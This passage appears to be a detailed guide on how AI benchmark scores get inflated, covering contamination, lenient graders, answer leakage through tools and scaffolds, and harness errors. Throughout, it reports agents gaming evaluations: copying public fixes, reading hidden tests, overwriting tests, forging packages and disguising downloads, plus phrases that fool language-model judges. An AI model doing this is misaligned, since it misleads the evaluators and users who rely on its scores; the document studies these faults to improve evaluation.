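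In July 2026 Cursor and SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, which they trained together. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* discloses in a footnote that the training data accidentally included an earlier snapshot of the Cursor codebase. Cursor wrote that this gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, though "the exact impact is unclear", and that it therefore left the benchmark out of the launch results. Cursor didn't date the snapshot, so outsiders can't tell whether the model saw finished solutions or only the code around them. In November, Cursor's leaderboard for a newer version of the benchmark listed Grok 4.6 and 4.7 but not 4.5. Outsiders had almost no chance of finding this error themselves, because both the code and the training data were private.

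The same month, outsiders did find contamination in Soofi S, an open model from a German consortium. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* that the team had built a dataset of paraphrased questions from the training portions of 25 benchmarks, using software that selected data by label. GPQA has no training portion, but its publishers distribute the whole test under the default label "train", so paraphrases of GPQA Diamond questions went into the training data in English and German.

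The team tracked benchmark scores during training and noticed nothing unusual. GPQA Diamond rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, about 22 more correct answers out of 198, while HumanEval, a coding benchmark, rose by 18.3 points. The paraphrase dataset made up only about 0.05% of the data for that phase. People outside the project found the questions in the published dataset shortly after release. The team confirmed the finding, found three more benchmarks with the same problem, and withdrew its GPQA scores.

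It now checks each dataset against a list of genuine training portions, which addresses the cause. It also searches the final mixture for overlapping text, though that search might well have missed these paraphrases.

### What an evaluator can settle alone

An outside evaluator can often show that a model has memorized particular tasks, but can rarely rule out contamination. Without the training data, they can't search for copies of the tasks, and a model may have seen a task even if it fails to recite it. Some methods test whether a benchmark's text is unusually predictable to a model, but they need output probabilities that many companies don't provide, and *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evidence that the signals are weak in modern models. Angulo and colleagues accept "unknown" as a valid answer in their form for reporting contamination, which is better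 than assuming that a score is uncontaminated because nobody has found a problem.

The developer can search the training data for test tasks, including paraphrases, and name the affected tasks so that evaluators can recompute their scores without them. Some developers already do part of this. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that the launch announcements for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both had footnotes about memorised SWE-bench tasks. Even a thorough search can't determine exactly how much contamination raised the score. Measuring that would require training a second model without the material, which is far too expensive for a large model.

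A second evaluator who runs the same public tasks will reproduce the inflated score, because the contamination is in the model. If contamination adds 8 points, one team may get 63% instead of 55% and another 62% instead of 54%. Only different tasks, such as a private set, can reveal the inflation.

Contamination could lift a single evaluator's score above the rest if that evaluator's prompt happens to trigger the model's memory, for instance by including the task IDs. Otherwise, even a contaminated score can help someone check that a hosting company is running the model properly, because contamination inflates the reference score and the host's score equally.

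## Graders that pass work they should fail

A lenient grader gives credit for wrong answers, whereas contamination can help a model give right answers that it could not have worked out. Most graders are lenient somewhere, because they check something simpler than the task itself, such as whether a certain word appears in the answer. A model can sometimes pass that check without doing the task.

### How each type of grader errs

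Unit tests catch only the mistakes that someone thought to test for. In one SWE-bench Verified task, Django passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The human-written fix converts the password to text first. The benchmark's tests use only passwords that are already text, so 25 fixes by AI agents passed without the conversion.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found these repairs by strengthening the benchmark's tests. A language model wrote tests for code that the original tests never ran. It then wrote subtly wrong repairs that still passed, and further tests to catch them. Of 11,041 passing repairs from the 30 highest-ranked agents, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

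The true share of wrong repairs may be lower, because the new tests probably reject some correct repairs, although Yu and colleagues tried to remove tests that fit only one solution. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites earlier estimates of 12.75%, from a manual review of 251 repairs by a GPT-4 agent, and 7.8%, the average for three systems on SWE-bench Verified. Even the lower estimate would reduce a score of 79% by about 6 points.

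Some graders instead run the submitted code on random inputs and compare the results with those of a reference program. KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast graphics-processor code, did this but varied only the inputs' values, not their shape or memory layout. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, re-examined a published set of solutions and found that the benchmark had overstated the share that were correct by about 31 percentage points.

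Answer matching compares the model's reply with a stored answer. A grader that only searches the reply for the word "Paris" also accepts "Lyon or Paris" and "not Paris". A few tasks in τ-bench, where agents handle customer service for an airline and a shop, use this kind of grader, and an agent can pass them by outputting the whole database.

Other graders check the state of the environment after the agent finishes. In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should leave the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks, so it scores 38% overall, higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o.

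A state check can also rely on the wrong evidence. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack websites. For one type of attack, its grader searched the database log for a particular command but didn't check that the command had run. Zhu and colleagues found that this flaw overstated performance by 32.5 points.

Language models can grade free text that simple programs can't, but an answer's wording can sway them. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that superficial phrases containing no solution could earn a pass, even when the judge had the correct answer for comparison. According to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), such phrases succeeded as much as 80–90% of the time, and the vulnerable judges included GPT-4o and Claude 4. That is a good reason to test any judge, though those models are now old, so the figure is a poor estimate of how often a current one errs.

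### Exploitable benchmarks and exploited scores

Zhu and colleagues based the Agentic Benchmark Checklist on faults like these, drawing on 17 widely used benchmarks and earlier fault reports. The checklist covers whether an agent can solve the tasks only by using the ability being tested, whether a pass means that it solved them, and whether the benchmark's publishers disclose its weaknesses. The researchers applied it to ten benchmarks and ran experiments to confirm their findings. Seven had flawed tasks, seven had flawed grading, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the tests and score 100% without doing any of the work.

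A team at the University of California, Berkeley, automated the search for such weaknesses. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the team's exploit agent, without solving a single task, scored about 100% on six of eight prominent benchmarks, 98% on GAIA (questions for a general assistant) and 73% on OSWorld (tasks in desktop software).

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe their tool BenchJack, a coding agent with instructions for auditing a benchmark. It first maps how the benchmark computes a score, then searches for eight known types of flaw, and finally writes a program that aims for the highest score without solving any tasks. The program must start the benchmark in the normal way and use only information and actions available to a model during a test.

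Wang, Li and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten benchmarks, where it reported 219 flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. In the most damaging flaws, the agent and the grader shared an environment, or the grader trusted output that the agent could alter. Patches blocked nearly all the original exploits, but when BenchJack searched again, its success rate fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Three rounds of patching brought the rate below 10% on those four, and to zero on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld.

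These audits show that a model could get a near-perfect score by attacking the grader, but not that any particular score was obtained that way. A model that used one of these exploits on every task would score close to 100%, so a suspicious 71% would have to come from exploits on only some tasks or from ordinary mistakes that the grader missed. The agents that forgot to convert the Django password probably made an honest mistake.

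Evidence about a particular score has to come from the attempts behind it. The SWE-bench and KernelBench corrections came from regrading work that AI systems had submitted. The 38% figure for τ-bench is how much a do-nothing agent can gain, though Zhu and colleagues describe it as an overestimate. It doesn't measure how much another agent's score is inflated, because an agent that looks up the fare rules and correctly refuses to change the ticket has earned its pass.

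### Checks to run when a score looks too high

If one evaluator's score is far above the others, a good first check is whether they all used the same grader. If two evaluators have kept the work the model submitted, each can run the other's grader on it without running the model again. If this closes the gap, the difference was in the grading, and someone has to work out which grader is wrong. If the gap remains, both graders may still share a fault, but that fault explains the gap only if one evaluator's setup led the model to exploit it more often.

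Next, the evaluator can run a null agent, a program that does no real work, on the whole benchmark. The agent should score zero, or the guessing rate on multiple-choice questions. Several versions are worth trying, such as one that submits nothing, one that lists every possible answer and, for a language-model judge, one that always gives the same confident but empty reply. This check takes little effort and would have exposed the problem with τ-bench immediately.

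A grader can reject a null agent and still accept poor work, so it also needs known-wrong solutions that resemble correct ones. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, made them by removing a step from a correct solution or slightly changing a value. They also tested some graders with known-right solutions that differed from the reference only in harmless ways. Several official graders failed these tests:

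| Benchmark | What the grader received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (successor to τ-bench) | No work at all | Full marks on 23 of 146 tasks |
| τ²-bench | Correct solution with a step missing or a value changed | At least one accepted on 33 other tasks |
| DeepSWE (programming) | Human repair with one block of changes missing | Full marks on 36 of 106 tasks |
| MCP-Atlas (tool use) | Correct answer in different words | Rejected on 47 of 500 tasks |
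| MCP-Atlas | The same answer twice | Different verdicts on 72 of 500 tasks |

The MCP-Atlas grader is a language model whose instructions allow numbers to be up to 5% off. It accepted numbers that were 6% off on 40 tasks and rejected numbers that were 4% off on 100 tasks.

Someone has to confirm that the supposedly wrong solutions really are wrong. Zhang, Bai and colleagues made 133 altered versions of correct solutions to Terminal-Bench tasks, and the official tests accepted 44. On inspection, 10 of the 44 were false passes. The other 34 still met every requirement, often because the alteration had removed something unimportant.

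A grader that rejects artificial errors can still pass real agents' mistakes. On the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that Zhang, Bai and colleagues kept, the tests rejected every empty repair and every human repair with a line removed. But on the same benchmark, Yu and colleagues rejected about a fifth of the passing repairs by real agents. A missing line is probably easier to catch than a capable agent's plausible mistake, so evaluators should include real agents' wrong attempts among the known-wrong solutions they use to check a grader.

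The most direct check is to have people regrade a random sample of the passes without knowing the grader's verdict or which model did the work. Some failures should be mixed in so that the reviewers can't assume everything passed. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on data analysis in several stages, checked its labels for 60 decisions against blind expert reviews. The experts agreed with the labels on 39 of the 40 decisions where the agent should have stopped and 16 of the 20 where it should have continued. The benchmark's developers reviewed the five disagreements and changed none of the labels, so a reviewer's objection does not by itself prove the grader wrong.

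A small sample is enough to test whether false passes explain a large lead. The evaluator reported 71% when the next best score was 55%. If 15 of those 71 points were false, about 21% of the passes would be wrong, and a random sample of 30 passes would contain about six wrong ones. The chance that it would contain none is less than 1 in 1,000. If 30 careful regrades turn up no false passes, grader error is therefore very unlikely to account for the lead. This assumes that reviewers can recognise a wrong answer, and they might well have missed the Django password bug.

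### Correcting the score

If an evaluator knows how often a grader errs, they can estimate what the score would have been with a perfect one. The false-pass rate $a$ is the share of wrong attempts that the grader passes, and the false-fail rate $b$ is the share of correct attempts that it fails. If the true pass rate is $\theta$, the observed rate $p$ will on average be

$$p = \theta(1 - b) + (1 - \theta)a$$

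Solving for the true rate gives

$$\theta = \frac{p - a}{1 - a - b}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula for language-model judges. Rogan and Gladen proposed it in 1978 to correct estimates of how common a condition is when the screening test is imperfect.

Suppose that a judge passes 82% of a model's answers, and that it has a false-pass rate of 20% and a false-fail rate of 5%. The corrected score is

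$$\frac{0.82 - 0.20}{1 - 0.20 - 0.05} = \frac{0.62}{0.75} \approx 0.827$$

So although the judge passes one wrong answer in five, the model's true score is slightly higher than the observed one. Most of its answers are correct, so there are few wrong ones to pass and many right ones to reject. If the evaluator had measured only the false-pass rate and assumed that the judge never rejects correct work, the result would have been

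$$\frac{0.82 - 0.20}{1 - 0.20} = 0.775$$

That is more than 5 points lower and would wrongly suggest that the judge had inflated the score. If a judge passes 20% of wrong answers and fails 5% of correct ones, the errors cancel out when the true score is 80%. The judge's score is too high when the true score is below 80% and too low when it is above.

| False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Corrected score if 82% observed | Corrected score if 60% observed |
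|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 82.7% | 53.3% |
| 20% | 0% | 77.5% | 50.0% |
| 0% | 5% | 86.3% | 63.2% |
| 40% | 5% | 76.4% | 36.4% |

The false-pass rate is the share of wrong answers that a grader passes. It is easy to confuse with the share of passes that are wrong, which is what reviewers find when they regrade only passes. After Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified, they found that about 21% of the top agent's passes were wrong. If the stronger tests were right and the original tests never rejected correct work, the agent's repairs were wrong on 37.8% of the tasks. The original tests passed wrong repairs on 16.6% of all tasks, so their false-pass rate was 16.6/37.8, or 44%. Using 21% in the formula instead of 44% would give a corrected score of about 73%, well above the 62.2% measured with the stronger tests.

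The corrected score is also less certain than the original. Lee and colleagues' formula for its margin of error includes the uncertainty in both error rates. Suppose the evaluator measured the judge's error rates of 20% and 5% on 100 wrong and 100 correct answers, and the benchmark has 500 tasks. The corrected score of 82.7% then has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 76% to 89%, which is too wide to tell whether the judge raised or lowered the score.

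With a poor judge, the correction is nearly useless. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when the correction's denominator is small. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for customer transactions that recognised only about a fifth of the known types of failure. If a judge passes 80% of wrong answers and fails 5% of correct ones, the denominator is 0.15, so every point of error in the observed score becomes almost 7 points in the corrected one. An evaluator with such a judge should replace it.

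A grader's error rates measured on one model may be wrong for another. A stronger model's wrong answers tend to look more convincing, and a model that has learned to produce answers that graders tend to pass may have a much higher false-pass rate. It is safest to measure the rates on a sample of the attempts that produced the score.

### When the higher score is a repair

Grading faults can also hold scores down. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), 42% of the problems had errors, of which Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338 problems in the benchmark. Scores rose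 across the board while rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's posts.

Kirgis and colleagues list two similar cases. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks that METR uses, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce published results, the grader accepted too narrow a range of values, which led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. τ-bench's airline tasks are too lenient, since a do-nothing agent scores 38% on them, but a review by Kirgis and colleagues found that they were also too strict. Faulty and ambiguous tasks had led to an underestimate of nearly 50% in how often leading agents passed a task on all five attempts.

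It is unclear which kind of fault is more common. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major faults in 25.7% of them, ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety. When people checked 56 of its major findings, they fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. Removing the tasks with faults raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.

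That rise suggests that the faults mostly held scores down, but the auditor's instructions reserved the "major" label for faults that make a task unsolvable, so it was bound to find many such tasks. Zhang, Bai and colleagues looked for errors in both directions. In the graders of 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, their AI auditor reported 91 faults that made grading too lenient and 29 that made it too strict. The researchers confirmed only 36 of its findings by running a test case, so the ratio is approximate. One of the lenient graders checked five totals from a set of customer transactions but not which customer each transaction belonged to, and it gave full marks to work that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

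An evaluator who scores 15 points above everyone else may be the only one using a corrected grader. The benchmark's version number may show whether this is the case. If it doesn't, the evaluator can run the old and new graders on the same stored attempts and pick out those that changed from fail to pass. If reviewers find that these attempts are correct, the higher score is the better one, and the other evaluators should regrade their results. Rescoring older models won't help much, because their scores would rise whether the new grader was more accurate or just more lenient.

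## Answers that reach the model through its tools or scaffold

A model that never saw a task in training can still pass it without solving it, if the answer is accessible through its tools or already in its instructions. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, pointed out in November 2025 that writing new tasks after the training cutoff doesn't prevent this kind of leakage. The agent sometimes finds the answer in a project's version history or on a web page. In other cases the scaffold provides the answer, and the model may do nothing wrong by using it.

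### When the agent finds the answer

CAISI searched the transcripts of its own past evaluations for agents that had found answers. On SWE-bench Verified, it had given agents internet access so they could install the software a task needed. OpenAI's o3 used that access to read newer versions of the library it was supposed to repair, for instance by installing the latest release and opening the source code. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles in which the agent must obtain a secret string, GPT-5 and o3 found walkthroughs that people had posted after the original contests. Agents also found one of the secret strings in a configuration file they could open.

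These cases were rare. CAISI found two such passes for o3 among 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, worth 0.4 points, and four on Cybench for the two models combined.

Some newer models look up answers far more often. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes Cursor's audit of 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 on its highest effort setting. In 57% of them, the model found the finished fix on the public web and copied it almost word for word. In another 9%, it took the fix from the version history, which was still in Cursor's copies of the tasks.

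An agent can start searching for an existing answer because of something it notices during ordinary work. One task in SWE-bench Multilingual, a sister benchmark, came from a 2019 bug in the data-processing tool jq. The agent couldn't reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on the machine, because that copy was newer than the fix. It concluded that someone had already fixed the bug and went looking for the fix.

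Private benchmarks have this problem too. Superconductor, which makes software for working with coding agents, tests agents on ten past changes to its own code. In *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, Rajendhran reports that agents retrieved the original solution from the company's repository in 49 of 339 attempts. They reused it directly in 32 of those attempts and consulted it while writing their own version in the other 17. Grok 4.5 accounted for 20 of the 49 cases, though it made only 30 attempts.

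### When the scaffold supplies the answer

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks. For τ-bench's airline tasks, it used an agent scaffold from the benchmark's official repository that first shows the model some worked examples. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that the file of examples contained tasks from the test. They had spent about $1,000 on these runs before an automated search of the transcripts revealed the problem, and they discarded every result from that scaffold.

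The models had only read what the scaffold gave them, so a search for agents behaving badly could easily have missed this leak. Repeating the test with the official agent would have reproduced the leak.

In a 2026 audit, *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks*, the group DebugML found thousands of instances of cheating in at least 28 benchmark submissions. One scaffold for USACO, a benchmark of 307 problems from a programming olympiad, inserted full solutions to 107 of them, or 35%. A model that would have solved 40% of those 107 problems unaided could gain up to 21 percentage points on the whole benchmark. The audit also lowered the score of the leading entry on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, from 81.8% to about 71.7%, which moved it to fourteenth place.

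Terminal-Bench's maintainers have described how answers got into two submissions. The setup step for an agent called Pilot uploaded each task's tests, which its developer called an accident left over from internal testing. ForgeCode's agent begins each task by writing a file of notes, and in several cases it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it there.

ForgeCode falls between the two kinds of leakage, because the agent did the searching but then worked from notes that already contained the answer. The maintainers changed the affected ForgeCode attempts to zero and removed Pilot from the leaderboard. Their rules treat an agent that exploits a loophole more leniently than a submitter who gives the agent task-specific information. That distinction is sensible for assigning blame, but it doesn't affect the measurement, because a pass obtained either way is false.

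Leakage through a scaffold is often easy to detect before the test. An evaluator can search the scaffold's prompts, example files and setup scripts for the text of the benchmark's tasks, tests and answers. It is also worth running the scaffold with a much weaker model. If that model solves problems that should be too hard for it, the scaffold is probably supplying the answers. Neither check would detect an agent that downloads a solution during the run, as ForgeCode's did.

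### From an available answer to an inflated score

An answer the agent could reach may not have affected the score. In all 339 of Superconductor's attempts, the agent ran commands in Git, the version-history tool, but it retrieved the solution in only 49.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit method called HackDetect. It first works out from the benchmark's description what the agent was supposed to see, and picks out suspicious events in the transcript. A language model then judges separately whether the test exposed something it should have withheld, whether the agent used it, and whether the result earned credit. It must cite specific places in the transcript, the submitted work and the grading record, and a further check confirms that those places exist.

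Two of their cases show why the steps need separating. In a task called `hash_join`, the agent had to write a fast program for matching records between two tables. The expected number of matches and a checksum of the output were stored in a folder on the same machine, so a program could have returned them without matching anything. The agent never read them, and its solution was genuine. In a SWE-Bench Pro task, the official repair and the hidden tests were also on the machine. The agent read both, ran the tests and confirmed that its own files were identical to the official repair, so its pass was false.

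Shao and colleagues applied the method to 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks. On Frontier Science, a benchmark of scientific research questions, they found misleading credit or a related fault in 331 of 494 passing attempts (67%), mostly because agents had located the source paper and copied its solution. On AutoLab, which includes `hash_join`, they found that 24 of 36 tasks had a usable shortcut, but they counted these tasks whether or not the agent took the shortcut, so the figure is not a rate of false passes. For five of the benchmarks, they looked only at transcripts that already seemed suspicious, so those rates don't describe the whole benchmark.

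To measure the effect on the score, they subtract the score without the shortcut from the score with it:

$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}$$

The researchers had a usable comparison in five cases, with gaps from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of these cases did not involve leaked answers. The gap of 1.00 came from a grader that gave full marks to an empty summary. In another case, which the researchers built themselves, the agent had to work out which variables caused which. The data happened to list causes before their effects, and using that order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639. The developers of the EdgeBench benchmark reported a third case, in which an agent reconstructed hidden target values from error messages over more than 400 submissions, for a gap of 0.835.

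The smallest gap, 0.447 on Frontier Science, is the least certain. It equals the difference between the average score of attempts that closely matched the source paper (0.850) and that of the remaining attempts (0.403), although Shao and colleagues describe it as a comparison on the same tasks without the source paper. If the two groups contained different mixes of easy and hard questions, part of the gap comes from question difficulty rather than copying.

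None of the five figures measures how far off a whole benchmark score is. A gap of 1.00 on one task adds one point to the score on a 100-task benchmark.

### Rerunning the tasks with the answer removed

An agent that copied an answer might have solved the task without it. The cleanest test is to run the same model on the same tasks in the same scaffold, with only the answer removed.

Cursor did roughly this for SWE-Bench Pro. It deleted the version history before the agent started and blocked the internet, except for approved sites for installing software packages. Opus 4.8 had originally scored 87.1%, and the auditor judged that it had retrieved the repair in 63% of its passes.

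| Treatment of the retrieved repairs | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 87.1% |
| Count them all as failures | about 32% |
| Rerun every task with history and web closed | 73.0% |

Although the model had copied most of its repairs, it could evidently have written most of them itself. The copied repairs were worth about 55 points, but the score fell by only 14.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the benchmark, reports a similar proportion. An unnamed frontier model passed 351 tasks on which it had copied fixes from GitHub, the site that hosts most open-source code. It still passed 237 of them (68%) when GitHub was blocked.

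Rerunning only the suspicious passes tends to exaggerate the drop in score, because the rerun includes no failures that could turn into passes. If a model solves a task 80% of the time, a fifth of its genuine passes will fail on a second attempt even when nothing has changed. Rerunning every task is better because chance can then raise the score as well as lower it. Dan and colleagues cite a parallel study in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. Chance alone would have produced roughly equal numbers, so nearly all of the drop came from the blocking.

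The drop depends heavily on the model and the setup. On SWE-Bench Pro, closing the history and the web lowered the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, by 20.7 points, but lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by less than 1. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.7 lost 4.3 points at its highest effort setting and 1.6 at medium effort. Jain also found that instructing a model to keep working without stopping made it look for answers more often. Evaluators therefore can't simply subtract a correction measured in someone else's setup from their own score, and whoever reports the high score has to do the rerun in the setup that produced it.

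A rerun can also change the ranking. In Superconductor's ranking, Grok 4.5 in Cursor's scaffold dropped from first place to eighth after the company removed the later history and blocked GitHub. The new leader, GPT-5.4, had not retrieved a solution in any attempt, even before the change.

It is hard to block every leaked answer without also blocking legitimate help. Cursor still let agents reach package sites, one of the routes o3 had used in CAISI's tests, so its 73.0% may include some leaked answers. Closing the web also removes documentation that an agent could legitimately have used, which may explain part of the drop. The first error would make the score too high and the second too low, and Cursor's comparison can't separate them.

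Dan and colleagues blocked all network traffic except the connection to the model. They also had to switch off the web tools that some scaffolds run outside the isolated test machine, because the block doesn't affect tools running there. The block worked even when Gemini disguised a download request as traffic to the model.

However, agents that could no longer download a software package sometimes forged one. The forgeries passed when the grader ran on the agent's own machine, but failed when Dan and colleagues applied the agent's repair to a fresh copy of the task and graded it there. An evaluator who closes the network should therefore also grade on a clean machine, or forgeries may inflate the rerun's score. Neither step removes what the model memorised in training.

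### When looking things up is allowed

Some benchmarks measure the ability to search, so an evaluator can't turn off web access. BrowseComp, for example, asks questions whose answers are hard to find online. Anthropic leaves search on and blocks pages that give away the answers. In a revision of the system card (the published test report) for Claude Opus 4.6, it disclosed that an improved scanner had flagged 11 of the model's passes in a multi-agent setup. Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran the 11 questions, and the model still got 8 right. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Counting all 11 as failures would have lowered the original score by about 0.9 points.

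Measuring leakage by turning search off can greatly overstate it, because this also removes the benefit of ordinary research. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested an agent called Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions. It scored 87.3% with web search and 72.5% without on one set, MedMCQA. The agent had come across the answer to nearly a quarter of the questions, but much of its other searching was ordinary research, so the 15-point difference is not all inflation. Across the six sets, the researchers put the inflation at no more than 4%.

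They distinguish three levels of leakage: search results that point to the benchmark, pages that contain the question or its source, and pages that contain the question with its answer. On MedMCQA, the agent scored lower when its search results pointed to the benchmark (86.1%) than when they didn't (90.2%). This is probably because harder questions led it to search more and so run into more such sites, since leakage is unlikely to make an agent worse. When it found a page containing the question with its answer, it scored 97.5%.

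Whether a search counts as leakage depends on what the score is supposed to measure. CAISI's definition covers information that the evaluator didn't intend the model to have and that wouldn't be available in the real situation the test imitates. An engineer with a new bug can read documentation and forum posts but can't copy a fix that nobody has written yet. Jain accepts that broad access may be part of the task when an evaluation is meant to test how well agents use everything around a real codebase.

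For a benchmark made from old, already repaired bugs, a reasonable protocol might draw the line like this:

| Resource | Allowed | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | Changes made before the bug report | Later changes, which may include the repair |
| Package sites | Installing software the task needs | Reading a newer release of the library under repair |
| Web search | Documentation and general background | Pages containing the repair or the hidden tests |
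| Worked examples in the prompt | Practice tasks from outside the test | Tasks from the test itself |

The evaluator should publish these rules with the score, including which sites the agent could reach and whether a pass still counts if the agent found the answer online. "Internet access: yes" is too vague, because it covers both Cursor's standard setup and one that lets agents use the internet only to install packages.

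Suppose one evaluator allows open search on SWE-Bench Pro and reports 87%, while another blocks it and reports 73%. Both may have followed their own protocols. The higher score accurately measures the share of old bugs the model can resolve when their fixes are online, but it is 14 points too high as a measure of how well the model repairs bugs without looking up the fix. The lower score is not evidence of weak elicitation. One evaluator has to rerun the tasks under the other's rules before anyone compares their skill.

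## Mistakes in the harness and in the analysis

A score can be too high even when every pass is genuine, because the score is a fraction and the evaluator can calculate it incorrectly. The harness may give the model extra attempts or lose failed ones, and the analysis may leave out difficult tasks or fit the wrong curve.

### Extra attempts

Suppose a model solves each task 60% of the time. If the evaluator runs every task twice and counts it as passed when either attempt succeeds, the expected score is

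$$1 - (1 - 0.6)^2 = 0.84$$

This measure is called pass@2, or pass@k for $k$ attempts, and the ordinary single-attempt score is pass@1. Pass@2 is a good measure if the evaluator labels it, but it is a mistake to report 84% as a single-attempt score.

A second attempt usually adds less than 24 points, because it doesn't help with tasks the model always or never solves. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and varied on the rest. If a model always solves 40% of the tasks, never solves 20%, and solves the other 40% half the time, its pass@1 is again 60%, but its pass@2 is 70%.

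Retrying after a failed grade has the same effect and is harder to notice, because the harness may save only the last attempt. Rerunning every failed task once also turns 60% into 84%. Harnesses sometimes need to retry because connections drop and machines crash, but the decision shouldn't depend on the grade. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on running computer infrastructure, excludes an attempt from the count only if it fails before the agent starts work. Once the agent has started, the attempt counts, so an agent can't get another try by breaking its own environment.

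Reruns can also leave an evaluator with more valid results than they need. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs faster, had 833 eligible runs from eight agents. It kept the three most recent runs for each agent and task, 768 in total, whatever their scores. Choosing the best runs instead would have raised the scores.

Publishing the best run of a benchmark instead of the average can also add a few points to a score. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, with three models and two scaffolds, and found that the pass@1 score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was used.

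An agent can legitimately produce several answers and keep one if it chooses without seeing the grades, for instance by majority vote. The evaluator should still report how many answers the agent produced. According to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, OpenAI used 64 answers per vote for o1 on AIME, a mathematics competition, but 8 for o3.

### Missing runs

Suppose 200 runs end in 120 passes, 60 failures and 20 crashes. The score is 120/200, or 60%, if the crashes count as failures, and 120/180, or 67%, if the evaluator drops them. If the hosting company had an outage that hit runs at random, 67% is the better estimate, because the other 180 runs are a fair sample. If the agent crashed the runs by using too much memory, 60% is correct. If nobody knows the cause, the score could be anywhere from 60% to 70%, because anywhere from none to all of the 20 crashed runs might otherwise have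 passed.

Dropping runs that reach the time limit can distort a score more. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues found in *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) that more than half of all failed attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1 were timeouts. The share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI scaffold to 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code. If an agent passes 60% of its attempts and half of its failures are timeouts, dropping those failures would raise its score to 75%. However, the benchmark grades whatever the agent has left behind when time runs out, and 11.8% of graded timeouts pass.

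Readers rarely learn how many runs are missing from a score. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, examined 50 popular codebases for training and evaluating models, and none reported failed or skipped runs next to the score. They found 31 cases in which the code dropped failures without showing a count. They also compared two SWE-bench Verified submissions based on GPT-4o. The SWE-agent scaffold had submitted no repair for 50 of the 500 tasks, and the Agentless scaffold had submitted none for four. The gap between their scores was 15.6 points when missing repairs counted as failures and 13.3 points when only submitted repairs were scored.

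The opposite mistake, recording ungraded runs as failures, can make another agent's valid score look unusually high by comparison. Liu (2026) examined HAL's results on τ-bench's airline tasks in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*. On the 41 tasks that use the database, a scaffold written for the benchmark led HAL's general-purpose agent by 13 points. But τ-bench grades a conversation only once it formally ends, and the general-purpose agent often stopped without ending it, so the grader checked only 51% of that agent's attempts, compared with 98% for the other scaffold.

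Liu graded the missing attempts from the stored records, which raised the general agent's score from 30% to 43% and closed the overall gap. Much of the gain came from tasks that an agent can pass by leaving the database unchanged, but the other scaffold had already received credit for such tasks. The fault was in the lower score, so an audit of only the higher score would have missed it. HAL's maintainers confirmed the fault and now mark the general agent's scores as lower bounds.

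### Missing tasks

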